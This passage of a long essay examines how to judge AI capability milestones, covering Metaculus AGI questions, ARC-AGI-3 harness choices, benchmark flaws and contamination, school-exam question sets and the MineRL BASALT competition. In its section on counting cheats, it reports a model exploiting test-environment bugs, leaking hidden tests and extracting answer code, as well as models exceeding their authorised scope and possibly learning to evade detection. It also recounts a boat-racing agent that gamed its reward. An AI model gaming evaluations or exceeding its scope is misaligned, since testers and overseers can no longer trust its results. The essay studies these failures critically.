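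In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, claimed that only the Atari game was left, according to Blockchain News. That may be fair to the spirit of the question, but the wording is stricter. The SAT score is no longer an obstacle, since GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics from Hendrycks and colleagues, but the limit on training data still is. Developers have probably used far more than ten SAT exams, so a model could score high enough and still fail the criterion. They also keep their training data secret, so people outside the company might not be able to tell whether a model had met it.

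The Turing test has also become a worse milestone over time. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so someone would have to organise an equivalent. Metaculus' administrators took the criterion to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this makes it the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. A judge could identify most current chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon and getting a polite refusal. The refusal reflects a developer's policy and doesn't show that the AI lacks an ability. A company could probably build a chatbot that passes as human more easily, but it has little reason to.

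Even the Atari criterion no longer means what it did. It was intended to test whether a system could learn an unfamiliar game from experience, but current models have very likely read guides to *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The question on the first general AI system includes a longer adversarial Turing test, in which judges can also send images and audio. The system must have the robotic skill to assemble an intricate model car from instructions. It must average 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of the problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, already averaged 88.7% on MMLU. The two benchmarks have become awkward criteria because developers moved on to harder tests, and by early 2025 most of the best models had no published score on either.

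This question is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. A system that could do every job a person does at a computer would still fail if it had no hands. A system could also pass without being able to carry out a month-long project or come up with a new scientific idea, because the criteria cover neither.

The median forecast in a 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was November 2027. By July 2026, the median in Metaculus' list of AGI questions was August 2028, nine months later, even though AI systems had improved a great deal in the meantime. The forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved only three months, from July 2032 in an August 2025 copy to October 2032 in July 2026.

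This is probably because the dates depend on more than ability. The weak question requires somebody to run an adversarial Turing test, vouch for the training data and have a system play an old video game. A confident and credible statement from the developers would also be enough, and the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen vote on any dispute. Some forecasters may also ignore the criteria and predict when AGI as they understand it will arrive. The date for the general system depends heavily on robotics. Neither date is a good estimate of when AI will be able to do most intellectual work.

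### One model, two harnesses

Better wording would have prevented most of these problems. But even a new, well-designed test can produce two very different results when its own makers run it.

In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of how AI handles unfamiliar problems, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

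GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the history when it gets long, a technique called compaction. ARC Prize tried six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, which gave the model twelve scores on the same set of games. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

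Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had complained about the official harness. The harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings customers get in its products.

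ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes results from both harnesses, but readers still mixed them up. The comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, but Astra's score came from the better harness and Sol's from the worse one. In the worse harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The news site TNW made the same mistake in its launch coverage and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

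Which score should count depends on what the milestone is for. The Standard harness is the right choice for ranking models. A capabilities timeline tracks what AI can do in the world, where people will use it with the best software they can get, so the higher score is more relevant. That score should count only if the developer offers the harness for general use and did not build it for the test. A harness with retained reasoning and compaction meets this condition, but one with hints about the games would not.

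Tools raise a similar issue. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run code, and it wrote maze solvers and planning programs for particular games. The people in the human baseline had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the harness results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

"Human level" is also ambiguous. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. With retained reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol was 62 points below human level by the first measure and 10 points below by the second. ARC Prize also bases its human action counts only on people who completed a level. The choice of definition hardly matters for Astra, which used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness,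 but it could have decided whether Sol counted as close to the milestone.

### Counting cheats

An AI system can also get the right result in a way that the test's designers did not intend. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

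The result depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If the milestone were a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, the model would miss it under METR's standard method but meet it under the other two.

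Counting cheats as failures makes sense because an employer who wants a program fixed gets nothing from a model that fools the checks. It may still understate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper limit was more than a year of round-the-clock work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots.

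METR's task suite was also near the limit of what it could measure. Only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a model's results on a few tasks can substantially change any estimate in that range.

A drop in observed cheating from one model to the next is not enough reason to worry less. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. That could be a real improvement, but METR warned in its report on Sol that it might become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Testers who find no cheating therefore need to show how thoroughly they looked for it.

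### Broken questions and leaked answers

Test items can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 and that became a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from a fix that programmers made to one of 12 open-source projects. The AI receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. To choose the problems, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidates, with three people checking each one.

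In February 2026 OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things that were not in the description. The remaining flawed problems had miscellaneous faults.

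About 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, so a perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements would score around 84%. The best AI score at the time was 80.9%. A milestone of 90% would have looked sensible in 2024, but a system could hardly have reached it legitimately.

A system can score well on a benchmark because its training data included the test questions or their solutions, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. The best score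 had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, so contamination could account for a gain of that size, although the model may have guessed some of the 31 correctly.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, changing its approach over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the problem description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their overall scores. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, so it isn't a neutral auditor, though it published examples that others can check.

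In psychology, a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified was meant to measure skill at software engineering. By 2026 its scores also reflected a model's memory of 12 popular projects and its luck at guessing unstated requirements, and nobody could separate the three. OpenAI concluded that improvements increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training. A contaminated test can still distinguish a weak programmer from a strong one, so the low scores of 2024 remain informative, but differences between scores near the top, where a pass mark usually lies, do not.

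OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rise that steep could reflect better programming, leaked answers or both, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, this time using an automated pipeline that went through the models' attempts and the records of their failures to flag likely flaws.

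Keeping the questions private is the most direct protection. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* notes that ARC Prize divides its games into public, semi-private and fully private sets. ARC Prize reported Astra's headline scores on the semi-private set. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Outsiders also have to rely on whoever holds the questions, because they can't inspect a private test for the kind of flaws that OpenAI found in a public one.

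### A rule for marking, and what it costs

These cases support a fairly strict rule. Mark a milestone as met only if:

1. The system passed under conditions that someone had written down before the test, in a harness that its developer offers for general use.
2. The test items were new to the system, and people have checked a sample of its failures and successes for flawed items.
3. The tester looked for cheating and counted every case as a failure.
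4. The result clears the pass mark even at the lower end of its margin of error.
5. Someone independent of the developer ran the test or repeated it.

GPT-5.6 Sol fails the fourth condition for a 40-hour time horizon, and would fail it even for an 8-hour one, because the lower end of METR's standard estimate is 5 hours. GPT-6 Astra does much better on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize ran the test itself on games that were not public, and the score of 99.9% leaves little room for a margin of error. If the milestone had allowed any general-purpose harness, it could be marked as met, subject to the checks for flaws and cheating. If it had specified the Standard harness, the model's score of 62.7% with that harness would fall short of any pass mark near the maximum. A milestone that named no harness would need new wording and a new test.

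Evaluations vary in how independent they are. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. A timeline should record such arrangements next to the result.

The rule delays the decision on whether a milestone has been met. Eighteen months passed between the release of SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's audit of it. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to Astra's results in about six months, so an audit that slow could finish a year after AI had met the milestone. Long tasks add to the delay because their human baselines take longer to measure. Newman points out that finding out how long a one-month project takes a person means paying somebody for a month to get a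 single data point.

An intermediate status limits the damage from mistaken reports. A milestone is marked "claimed", with the date, after a credible report that AI has passed, and "met" once the checks are complete. For the date, Metaculus sensibly uses the day on which the developers first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges reach their verdict much later. The record eventually shows the right date, although readers have to wait for it. If a later audit overturns the result, the milestone reopens, as should have happened when the ImageNet entry was withdrawn.

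How long to wait for confirmation that a milestone has been met depends on how the result will be used. A forecaster fitting a trend loses little by using only confirmed milestones. A government that wants a warning before AI becomes dangerous could lose most of its time to prepare if it waits. It should start reviewing its plans when a milestone is claimed, because it can call off the review if the claim turns out to be false but can't recover months spent waiting for an audit.

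## Milestones from question sets, from primary-school science to research mathematics

The test that Steiner labelled "easy?" is a set of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI. When it came out in 2018, none of the programs the institute tried did much better than guessing on the harder part. Five years later, the best AI system got almost everything right. AI systems have since made similar progress on harder question sets, and by September 2026 they had solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems.

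### The AI2 Reasoning Challenge

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of 7,787 multiple-choice questions, nearly all with four options. Examiners wrote the questions for American pupils aged about 8 to 13, and none requires a diagram.

Simple programs could answer many of the questions in earlier collections of exam questions, so researchers could raise their scores by improving those programs without addressing the hard questions. Clark and colleagues used two simple programs to separate the easy questions from the hard ones. The first searched 280 gigabytes of web text for a sentence that matched the question and one of the answers. The second picked the answer whose words appeared unusually often near the words of the question. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge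 Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

One Easy question is about which property of air a barometer measures. Many web pages state that barometers measure air pressure, so both programs get it right. A Challenge question is about which property of a mineral you can tell just by looking at it (lustre, mass, weight or hardness). People don't bother to write down that you can see lustre, so the search finds nothing useful. The second program wrongly picks hardness because "mineral" and "hardness" so often appear together.

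The filter selected questions that were hard for those two programs, not necessarily for children. Questions for 8th-graders make up 41% of each set, and the other grades are distributed similarly in both. Clark and colleagues gave no human baseline, so a milestone such as "does as well as a 10-year-old" would have needed a trial with 10-year-olds. The best system they tested scored 27% on the Challenge Set, which is within the margin of error of the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the systems scored between 55% and 65% on the Easy Set.

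This ARC is unrelated to the ARC-AGI games, despite the name. The games descend from a set of 1,000 puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Unlike school science questions, which mostly test learned knowledge, those puzzles require as little of it as possible.

### Aristo's A in science

The Allen Institute began working on exam questions in 2014 with a project called Aristo. The first version scored well below 50% on 4th-grade multiple-choice questions. In 2016 the best AI system got 59.3% on an 8th-grade science exam. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo had scored 91.6% on New York State's 8th-grade exam and more than 83% on the one for 12th grade, the last year of high school.

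Aristo combined eight programs, including the two types used to filter the ARC questions. Most of the improvement came from the programs built on large language models, which had only recently appeared.

The scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about 25% of the 8th-grade exam. Aristo did not attempt the rest: multiple-choice questions with diagrams (another 25%), written-answer questions with diagrams (45%) and written-answer questions without diagrams (5%). New York combines the exam with laboratory work in a ratio of about 60 to 40 and expects an overall score of 65%. If every question carries equal weight, a pupil who got full marks in the laboratory and on Aristo's part of the exam, but left the rest blank, would score about 55% overall. Aristo's part was larger in the other grades, at about 45% of the 4th-grade exam and 40% of the 12th-grade one.

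The result looks solid within that part. Aristo averaged 93.3% on the 8th-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began and were not in its training data. A version that saw only the answer options scored 38%, so the options alone revealed little about the correct answers. When the researchers added four wrong answers to each question, chosen to fool the system, and retrained it, its score fell by only about 10%.

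But Aristo lacked some abilities that any pupil with such a score would have. Clark and colleagues tested it on questions about short stories. In one, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and then takes the milk, and the question is how many objects he is holding. Aristo got 6% of the questions right. Guessing would have earned 25%, but Aristo tended to answer "three". When asked how long the Moon takes to go around the Earth, it retrieved several sentences giving the figure as 27.3 days, but chose 365 days from the options of 7, 30, 90 and 365.

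The record on the ARC Challenge Set also rose during 2018, from 31.7% to 42.3%, according to *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Rewriting with Background Knowledge* (2018). In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score as 96.3%, ten points above the previous best. GPT-4 therefore missed about 43 of the 1,172 test questions, too few to tell apart the better models that came later. Steiner's guess was right, since his "easy?" test lasted only 19 months after his comment.

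Weaker systems can still have room to improve on a question set that the best systems have saturated. As late as May 2026, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used the Challenge Set to compare smaller models that anyone can download.

### School mathematics and professional exams

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic. In one, the solver must work out how many cookies each person gets when a woman bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people.

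GSM8K has two very different human standards. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) thought that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. But when OpenAI gave some of the problems to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, they scored 60%. OpenAI's own system scored 55% on the same problems, so at release it was 5 points below the children and 45 points below the perfect score expected of a bright middle-school student.

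Cobbe and colleagues also estimated that, with the usual training method, a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to reach 80%. That is about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, the largest model they used. They already had a better method, in which the model writes 100 solutions and a second model picks the most promising one. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

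By March 2023, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla held the GSM8K record at 87.3%. It used a similar way of ranking solutions, although Chinchilla has only 70 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3. GPT-4 then scored 92.0%. OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's practice problems in GPT-4's training data and prompted the model to write out its steps. Writing out steps had made a large difference in 2021, when a small model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% after Cobbe and colleagues trained it to give only the final answer. The estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters was a reasonable extrapolation, but it assumed that the method would stay the same.

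MMLU is older than GSM8K but covers more advanced material. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, got 34.5% right. The researchers estimated expert performance at 89.8%, but no person or group achieved that score. For each subject, they used the result of a test-taker who did better than 95% of candidates, or an educated guess if they had no such result.

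With these two baselines, "human level on MMLU" could refer to very different scores. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and a smaller system called UnifiedQA scored 48.9%, so AI was ahead of the crowd workers from the start. AI did not come near the experts until March 2023, when GPT-4 reached 86.4%. GPT-4o's 88.7% in 2024 was about one point below the expert figure, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate. AI also improved faster than forecasters expected. In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models* reported a score for DeepMind's model Gopher that forecasters in September had not expected any system to reach before June 2022.

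### Graduate science and research mathematics

GPQA, released at the end of 2023, is a set of graduate-level science questions that people can't answer just by searching the web. Experts reviewed and tried one another's questions, which confirmed, for example, that physicists find the chemistry questions very hard.

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, considers GPQA a success because it lasted about two years. Scores jumped when OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. GPQA remained useful, while some mathematics benchmarks that were supposed to be hard immediately became useless. He thinks GPQA became saturated only in the winter of 2025. He attributes its success to the work that went into it, which made it more expensive than most benchmarks of its time.

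In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues tried to build a final exam of this kind, with 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. They tested the questions on the leading models and kept those that the models failed. The best models scored below 10% when the exam came out in January 2025, partly because of this filter. As with ARC's Challenge Set, the low first score is therefore weak evidence of how long the benchmark will last.

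Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, is meant to resemble research. It opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best AI score was about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. The revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI.

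The two Tier 4 scores come from different sets of problems, so part of the rise could be due to the corrections. Flawed problems limit the highest possible score, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. If errors were as common in Tier 4 as in FrontierMath overall, and each one made its problem impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58% on the original version. The best AI of July 2025 scored far below that, so most of the improvement must be real.

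### How long each set lasted

| Question set | Released | Human comparison | Best AI score near release | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge Set | March 2018 | None given | 27% | 96.3% (March 2023) | 5 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Crowd workers 34.5%; experts 89.8% (estimate) | 48.9% | 86.4% (March 2023) | 2½ years |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | Children aged 9 to 12: 60% | 55% | 92.0% (March 2023) | 17 months |
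| GPQA | End of 2023 | Hard for scientists from other fields | – | Saturated (winter 2025) | About 2 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | – | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |

The oldest question set lasted longest and the newest was mastered fastest, but the acceleration was not steady, since GPQA outlasted the older GSM8K. AI's starting scores also differed. It began at 55% on GSM8K and near zero on Tier 4, so mastering Tier 4 in 14 months is more impressive than mastering GSM8K in 17. Three of the sets have the same end date because GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Its 86.4% on MMLU left more room for improvement than its scores on the other two.

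### The order of schooling

The table roughly follows the school progression in Karnofsky's convenient case, which ran from 4th grade to a PhD and beyond. School science, school mathematics and professional exams came first, then graduate science and finally research-level mathematics.

Much of that order comes from the order in which researchers write the tests. They usually build a harder set once AI has nearly mastered the last one, and AI can't pass a test before it exists. Finding out whether AI masters material in the order schools teach it would require giving the same system tests from several levels at once.

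AI systems' test scores have not always followed the order in which people learn the material. GPT-3 got 47.4% of MMLU's college medicine questions right and 35.0% of its college mathematics questions, but only 29.9% of its elementary mathematics questions. Aristo did about equally well on 4th-grade and 8th-grade exams, averaging 92.8% and 93.3% on those from 2017 to 2019. GPT-4 did about as well as a 90th-percentile candidate on a simulated bar exam, but OpenAI placed it between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for pupils in 10th grade and below. It did better on the AMC 12, the contest for older pupils, although OpenAI warned that its percentiles for both contests were uncertain.

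One reason is that schools start with what is familiar to children, which is not what is easiest for software. *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* points out that word problems about the real world are common in primary school and extremely rare in advanced university mathematics. To solve the one about cookies, you have to know that a dozen is twelve and that sharing equally means dividing. A problem in abstract algebra usually states everything it depends on, so it may be easier in that respect for a system with little common sense.

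GPT-3 had a related problem with elementary mathematics. Asked to continue a standard abbreviation for the order of operations, it correctly listed parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the model picked up facts more easily than procedures. Schoolchildren spend years practising procedures, and their exams in those years test them heavily.

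I think Karnofsky's doubt holds up. After Aristo passed 8th-grade science in 2019, waiting for an AI to pass 9th grade would have been no useful guide to what came next, because GPT-4 did well on school science, arithmetic and law exams all at once. The ladder was still useful as a rough warning, because AI solved research-level problems last, seven years after Aristo's result. But nobody could have used it in 2019 to predict whether that would take seven years or thirty. The top rungs of Karnofsky's ladder were earning a PhD and publishing a paper, rather than question sets. Both require choosing a problem and working on it for months or years.

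### Why the ability did not come with the exam

GPT-4 scored 86% on the theory questions for the Certified Sommelier exam. For a person, a high score on these questions is a fair sign of skill with wine, even though they don't test tasting, because hardly anyone learns all that theory without drinking some wine. A language model can learn the theory from text alone, without tasting wine, so its score is not evidence that it can do anything else a sommelier does.

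Exam writers also leave out what all candidates can already do. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Clark and colleagues cite, has argued that standardised tests don't directly test simple counting, a sense of time or the recognition of impossible situations, because these are easy for people. An examiner wouldn't ask how many objects someone is holding, for example. Exams for humans are therefore least likely to reveal the gaps that matter most in a machine.

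The exam format hides other gaps in ability. Exam questions are the kind of closed task Newman warned about, and they take only minutes to answer. With multiple choice, a system only has to rank the options, which it can sometimes do on weak evidence. When OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results, it acknowledged in the same report that the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations, not fully reliable and unable to learn from experience.

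Two of Epoch AI's benchmark builders disagree about how much to blame the tests. Burnham thinks people expect too much of them. In his view, a model that does well on GPQA will very probably solve other self-contained, graduate-level science problems, and GPQA never measured more than that. Tom Adamczewski sees more of a problem with the tests. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of such questions correctly, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than followed. He has seen this pattern often enough to suspect that long, messy, real-world work may be inherently difficult to turn into a benchmark.

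Burnham replies that the scores did point to something big. They helped persuade investors to spend enormous sums on AI, and customers now pay for it too. He also thinks GPT-4's ease with language would have made it one of the major technologies of the decade even if progress had stopped there. Adamczewski doubts that the even earlier systems that first did well on Winograd schemas would have changed much by themselves.

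They both accept that a high score carries over to similar tasks, but neither can say exactly how similar a task has to be. It is therefore safest for a timeline to name the milestone after the task rather than the profession. "Solves unseen, self-contained science problems at graduate level" accurately describes a milestone that AI has met, but GPQA can't settle whether AI "has PhD-level ability in science". The narrower milestone is still useful because a system that failed it would be unlikely to replace scientists. Meeting it therefore removes one reason to think that AI that could replace scientists is far away.

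### What could replace the question sets

*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) argued that the design behind most of these question sets no longer works. The tasks are text-only and easy to grade, they take an expert a few hours at most, and human experts do them better than AI. New tests now have to drop at least one of those four conditions. Epoch AI doesn't favour dropping any particular one, and thinks each option leaves plenty of room for new tests, though they will take more time and money.

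Dropping the text-only condition is the easiest option. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them and gave AI systems the instruction manual. For each part, the systems had to find the step that first used it. The best models got about 40% right, while informal trials suggested people could do the whole task in well under half an hour. Epoch AI thinks one person can still make an interesting test of this kind in a week. It also expects AI's grasp of images to keep improving fast, so such tests may not stay difficult for long.

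Longer tasks may stay difficult for AI for longer, but not all of them do. On one benchmark that requires a model to keep track of a very large amount of text, scores stayed below 40% until Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 80%. Epoch AI sees more promise in long runs of strategy games, where people improve with practice, and in huge software projects. Adamczewski has built a software test called MirrorCode, in which an AI has to recreate an existing program without seeing its code. He meant it to be very hard, but before its release AI could already do a task that he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

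If tasks don't have to be easy to grade, AI can enter contests that people already judge. In 2025, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, marked AI systems' proofs by the same criteria as the students'. According to Burnham, Google's entry was anonymous. Epoch AI suggests having AI try to win a best-paper award at a machine learning conference, publish an article in a law review or win a prize in a short-story contest.

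I find this the most useful of the four changes for a capabilities timeline because the pass mark already exists, people outside AI companies apply it, and winning matters to the profession. Newman's milestone for new theorems has the same advantage, since journals already have editors and referees. However, a contest may happen once a year and produce a single result, so it can show that AI has reached a level but is a poor way to track progress toward it.

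The last option is to set tasks that no human has been able to do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, but whose solutions a program can check. There is no human baseline, so each problem is best treated as a separate milestone. Suitable problems are hard to find because few important open questions have answers that a program can verify.

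That restriction is becoming more of a problem as AI produces more mathematics. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians will have to read those before anyone can mark a milestone as met.

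## Milestones for acting, from Minecraft to household robots

In an embodied task, an AI controls a simulated or physical body in an environment that, unlike an exam question, changes as the AI acts. An early mistake can therefore ruin everything that follows. MineRL BASALT, the test Steiner labelled "hard?", is a competition of this kind set in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a large world, gather materials and build with blocks. AI has done much worse on BASALT than on the science questions Steiner labelled "easy?", and robots have made similarly uneven progress with real chores.

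### Tasks in words, with people as judges

Researchers often train an agent, a program that acts by itself, with a reward function, which is a formula that awards points for what the agent does. It is hard to write one that captures what people want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle forever collecting bonus items, because that scored more than finishing the race. With such failures in mind, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, set four tasks in words alone:

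- *Find a cave.* The agent starts on a plain and has to look for a natural cave.
- *Make a waterfall.* The agent starts in the mountains with water, builds a beautiful waterfall and takes a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view at a moment it chooses counts as the picture.
- *Build an animal pen.* The pen has to stand next to a village house and hold a pair of the same farm animal.
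- *Build a village house.* The house has to match the style of the village, and the agent may not damage anything nearby.

It would be very hard to write a program that recognises a beautiful waterfall, so people judge the agents. A judge who has read the task description watches videos of two agents attempting the task in the same world, then picks the better one or calls a draw.

A rating system called TrueSkill turns these judgements into scores. It keeps two numbers for each agent, an estimate of its skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Each judgement shifts the estimate, and the shift is larger while the uncertainty is high. The organisers then put the ratings for each task on a common scale and average the four results:

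score = (agent's rating − average rating) ÷ (standard deviation of the ratings, or 1 if that is larger)

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings are spread. Dividing by at least 1 stops tiny differences from deciding the contest on a task where every agent does about equally badly.

A score of 0 means average for that year's field, so an agent's score would fall if better rivals entered. Relative scoring suits a competition, but a milestone needs a fixed pass mark. The simplest would require that, on every task, judges prefer the agent's video to an experienced player's at least as often as the reverse.

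### The 2021 and 2022 competitions

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. The top three averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and each did best on a different task. The table of scores in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) doesn't include human players, but the organisers noted that even the best agents found caves far less often than people do. All the agents did about equally badly at building the village house.

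Teams had a better starting point in 2022, because OpenAI had released Video PreTraining (VPT), a model that could already move around a Minecraft world. VPT learned mostly by imitating players in online videos. These videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so OpenAI recorded about 2,000 hours of paid play, including the keys and mouse movements, and trained a first model to infer the player's actions from the picture. That model then labelled a huge collection of online videos with its estimates of the players' actions, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, and VPT learned to copy them.

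The organisers also had two expert players do the tasks in the same worlds as the agents. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,049 judgements from 65 people who had answered questions to show they knew the game.

| Task | Time limit | Average human time | Best AI score | Scores of the two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 3 minutes | 60 seconds | 0.56 | 1.94 and 2.52 |
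| Make a waterfall | 5 minutes | 84 seconds | 1.21 | 1.94 and 2.42 |
| Build an animal pen | 5 minutes | 119 seconds | 0.28 | 2.52 and 2.46 |
| Build a village house | 12 minutes | 391 seconds | 1.11 | 2.28 and 2.34 |

The winning team, GoUp, averaged 0.73, against 2.17 and 2.43 for the humans and −1.35 for an agent that acted at random. That is about 60% of the way from random play to the weaker human. But much of this was due to GoUp's programmers, who wrote the building steps by hand and used trained image-recognition models to find caves, animals and flat ground. The runner-up, UniTeam, averaged only 0.13. Its agent searched human recordings for the moment most like its own situation and copied what the player did next.

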